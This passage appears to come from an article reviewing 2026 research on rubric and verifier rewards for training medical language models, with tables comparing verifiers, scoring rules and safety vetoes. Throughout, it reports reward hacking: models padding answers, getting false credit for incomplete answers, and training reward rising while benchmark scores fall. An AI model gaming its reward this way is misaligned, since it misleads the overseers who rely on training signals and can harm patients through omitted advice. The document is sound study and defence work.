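A rubric also needs a verifier to decide which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with two verifiers and used the three frontier models as a stricter panel. "False credit" in the table means that the verifier newly accepted a criterion that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) |
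|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| False credit among newly accepted criteria | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Highest HealthBench score (0.214 before training) | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| Final HealthBench score | 0.277 | 0.316 |
| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |

With the weak verifier, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of their gain, while the training reward kept rising.

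Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of false credit from their medical and science runs. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a verifier might accept "Stop taking ibuprofen" when the criterion is "Tells the patient to stop ibuprofen and go to an emergency department". In another 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something that the answer only implied or didn't support as required. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, such as a related concept or the right general topic. About seven in ten false credits therefore went to answers with something missing, so a reward designed to penalize omissions can end up rewarding them.

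A developer might not predict this from a test of the verifier's accuracy. Medical experts had marked whether a set of answers met their criteria, and the team scored each grader against those marks with macro-F1, the average of F1 for passes and F1 for failures. The weak verifier scored 76.3, the strong one 80.2 and the panel 80.5. The weak verifier trailed by only about four points before training, but the gap became large once a model was being trained to produce answers that the verifier would accept.

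### Subtracting points for wrong content

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the incentive to pad. Three language models each wrote 20 to 30 criteria for a question, and the team kept only those that all three had proposed in some form. Two medical experts rated 99.3% of the kept criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% for criteria from a single model. But this filter would drop an unusual and important warning that only one model proposed.

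The team trained a 4B model on 5,166 questions with these rubrics and compared two scoring methods. Yes-or-no scoring gives 1 point for each criterion met and 0 otherwise. Three-state scoring gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content.

Under three-state scoring, adding a sentence with probability p of covering a criterion correctly and q of getting one wrong changes the expected reward by (p − q)/K. The expected reward therefore rises only if the sentence is more likely to be right than wrong. Because an omission scores higher than an error, a model that is unsure of a drug dose can do better by leaving it out, even if the patient needs it.

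| | Yes-or-no scoring | Three-state scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward near the end | 0.780–0.802 | 0.751–0.753 |
| Average of six medical tests | 49.26 | 51.51 |
| HealthBench Hard | 32.71 | 36.40 |
| PubMedQA | 64.80 | 71.60 |
| Mean tokens per answer, last tenth of training | 5,223 | 4,738 |

(The reward ranges include runs with other rubrics or an extra training signal, while the other rows compare only the scoring.)

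Yes-or-no scoring produced a higher reward but a lower medical average than three-state scoring, which Zhu and colleagues see as consistent with reward hacking. But the two rewards aren't on the same scale. By definition, an answer with any wrong content scores lower under the three-state rule, so a higher yes-or-no reward would be expected even without hacking. The test results are better evidence, but half of three-state scoring's gain in the medical average comes from PubMedQA. On that test, training lowered the model's score from 76.40 under both rules, though by less with three-state scoring.

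Subtracting points shortened the answers by 9%, but they were still extremely long. The length penalty began only after 6,144 tokens, so a 4,700-token answer was not penalized. Both versions also scored much lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about form. The score fell from 87.25 before training to about 45.

The averages can also give the same score to answers that differ greatly in safety. An answer with two correct points and one wrong one scores 1/3, the same as an answer with one correct point and two missing. If the wrong point is a tenfold overdose, the second answer is far safer.

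### Does the judge prefer long answers?

In the Jaccard experiments, training with a judge produced 368-token answers, and the researchers suspected that the judge scored answers higher just for being longer. Zhu and colleagues tested for this bias more directly. When all eight answers in a group earned the same reward, they had Qwen3-32B compare the answers in pairs, in both orders, and counted a preference only if it stayed the same. Qwen3-32B chose the longer answer in 60 of 120 such cases. When they repeated the test with GPT-5.1, the share was 47%.

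This is somewhat reassuring, but with 120 comparisons the standard error is nearly five points, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. The judge also had the rubric, was told to put medical correctness first, and compared answers that had already tied. In the Jaccard experiments, GPT-4o had no rubric and the answers were less closely matched, so it may have behaved differently.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that the task affects a judge's apparent preferences as much as the choice of model does. The same three frontier models mostly favoured the longer answers when the rubric rewarded coverage, and the shorter ones when the instructions mentioned padding.

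### Comparing the substitutes

| Reward | What earns credit | What it can miss | Extra cost | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Text with a vector close to the reference's | One wrong word that changes the meaning | A small embedding model | Not reported, but a lone dash can pass |
| Concept codes | Medical concepts shared with the reference | Order, relations and reasoning | Software that assigns the codes | Each extra concept lowers the score |
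| Yes-or-no judge or verifier | Agreement with the reference | Useful content beyond the reference | A second language model | From 70 to 368 tokens in the Jaccard experiments |
| Rubric | Each listed item that the answer covers | Errors and padding that no criterion mentions | Writing the criteria, then a language model to check them | From 2,086 to 5,778 characters in Mahmoud and colleagues' run |
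| Rubric with negative points | The same, minus wrong content | Padding that is correct or off the list | The same | 9% shorter than with yes-or-no scoring |

A good judge can be expensive to run. In Zhu and colleagues' final run, the 32B judge occupied four of the eight graphics processors. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the strong verifier costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which helps explain why teams keep choosing weak verifiers. Concept codes and embeddings avoid most of this expense, but they again depend on a single reference.

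### Safety vetoes and other defences

Several general methods aim to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at every step, so the rubric keeps changing during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to show exactly when a model begins to exploit them.

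Stopping training early also helps. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. Under the weak verifiers, it stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, which the training reward did not reveal.

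A veto is stricter than negative points because good qualities can't make up for a violation. Lai and colleagues used one in Doctor-R1, an 8B model trained to question simulated patients over several turns. A judge scores each turn from −5 to +5 on eight qualities. Safety, reasoning and accuracy each have a weight of 1.0, information gathering 0.8, completeness and faithfulness to the expert standard 0.7 each, and empathy and humility 0.5 each. The reward is normally the weighted average divided by 5, but a negative safety score sets it to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75.

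An average alone can give an unsafe reply a positive reward. A reply that scores −5 for safety and +5 for everything else would receive 0.68 without the veto, but −1 with it.

The measured benefit of the veto was small. Lai and colleagues report unsafe replies in 0.8% of test cases with the veto and 1.8% without it. On 500 cases, that would be four and nine replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They used their own evaluator to identify unsafe replies, and during training that evaluator was Qwen3-8B, the same model the policy started from. The HealthBench score for emergency referrals, judged by GPT-4.1, was also slightly higher with the veto, at 54.44 compared with 52.72.

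The veto also works better against harmful advice than against harmful omissions. Lai and colleagues define the safety score as a penalty for harmful advice and unsafe recommendations, so a reply that fails to tell the patient what to do next may lose points only for completeness, which has no veto. If that reply scored −5 for completeness and +5 on everything else, it would still earn 0.77.
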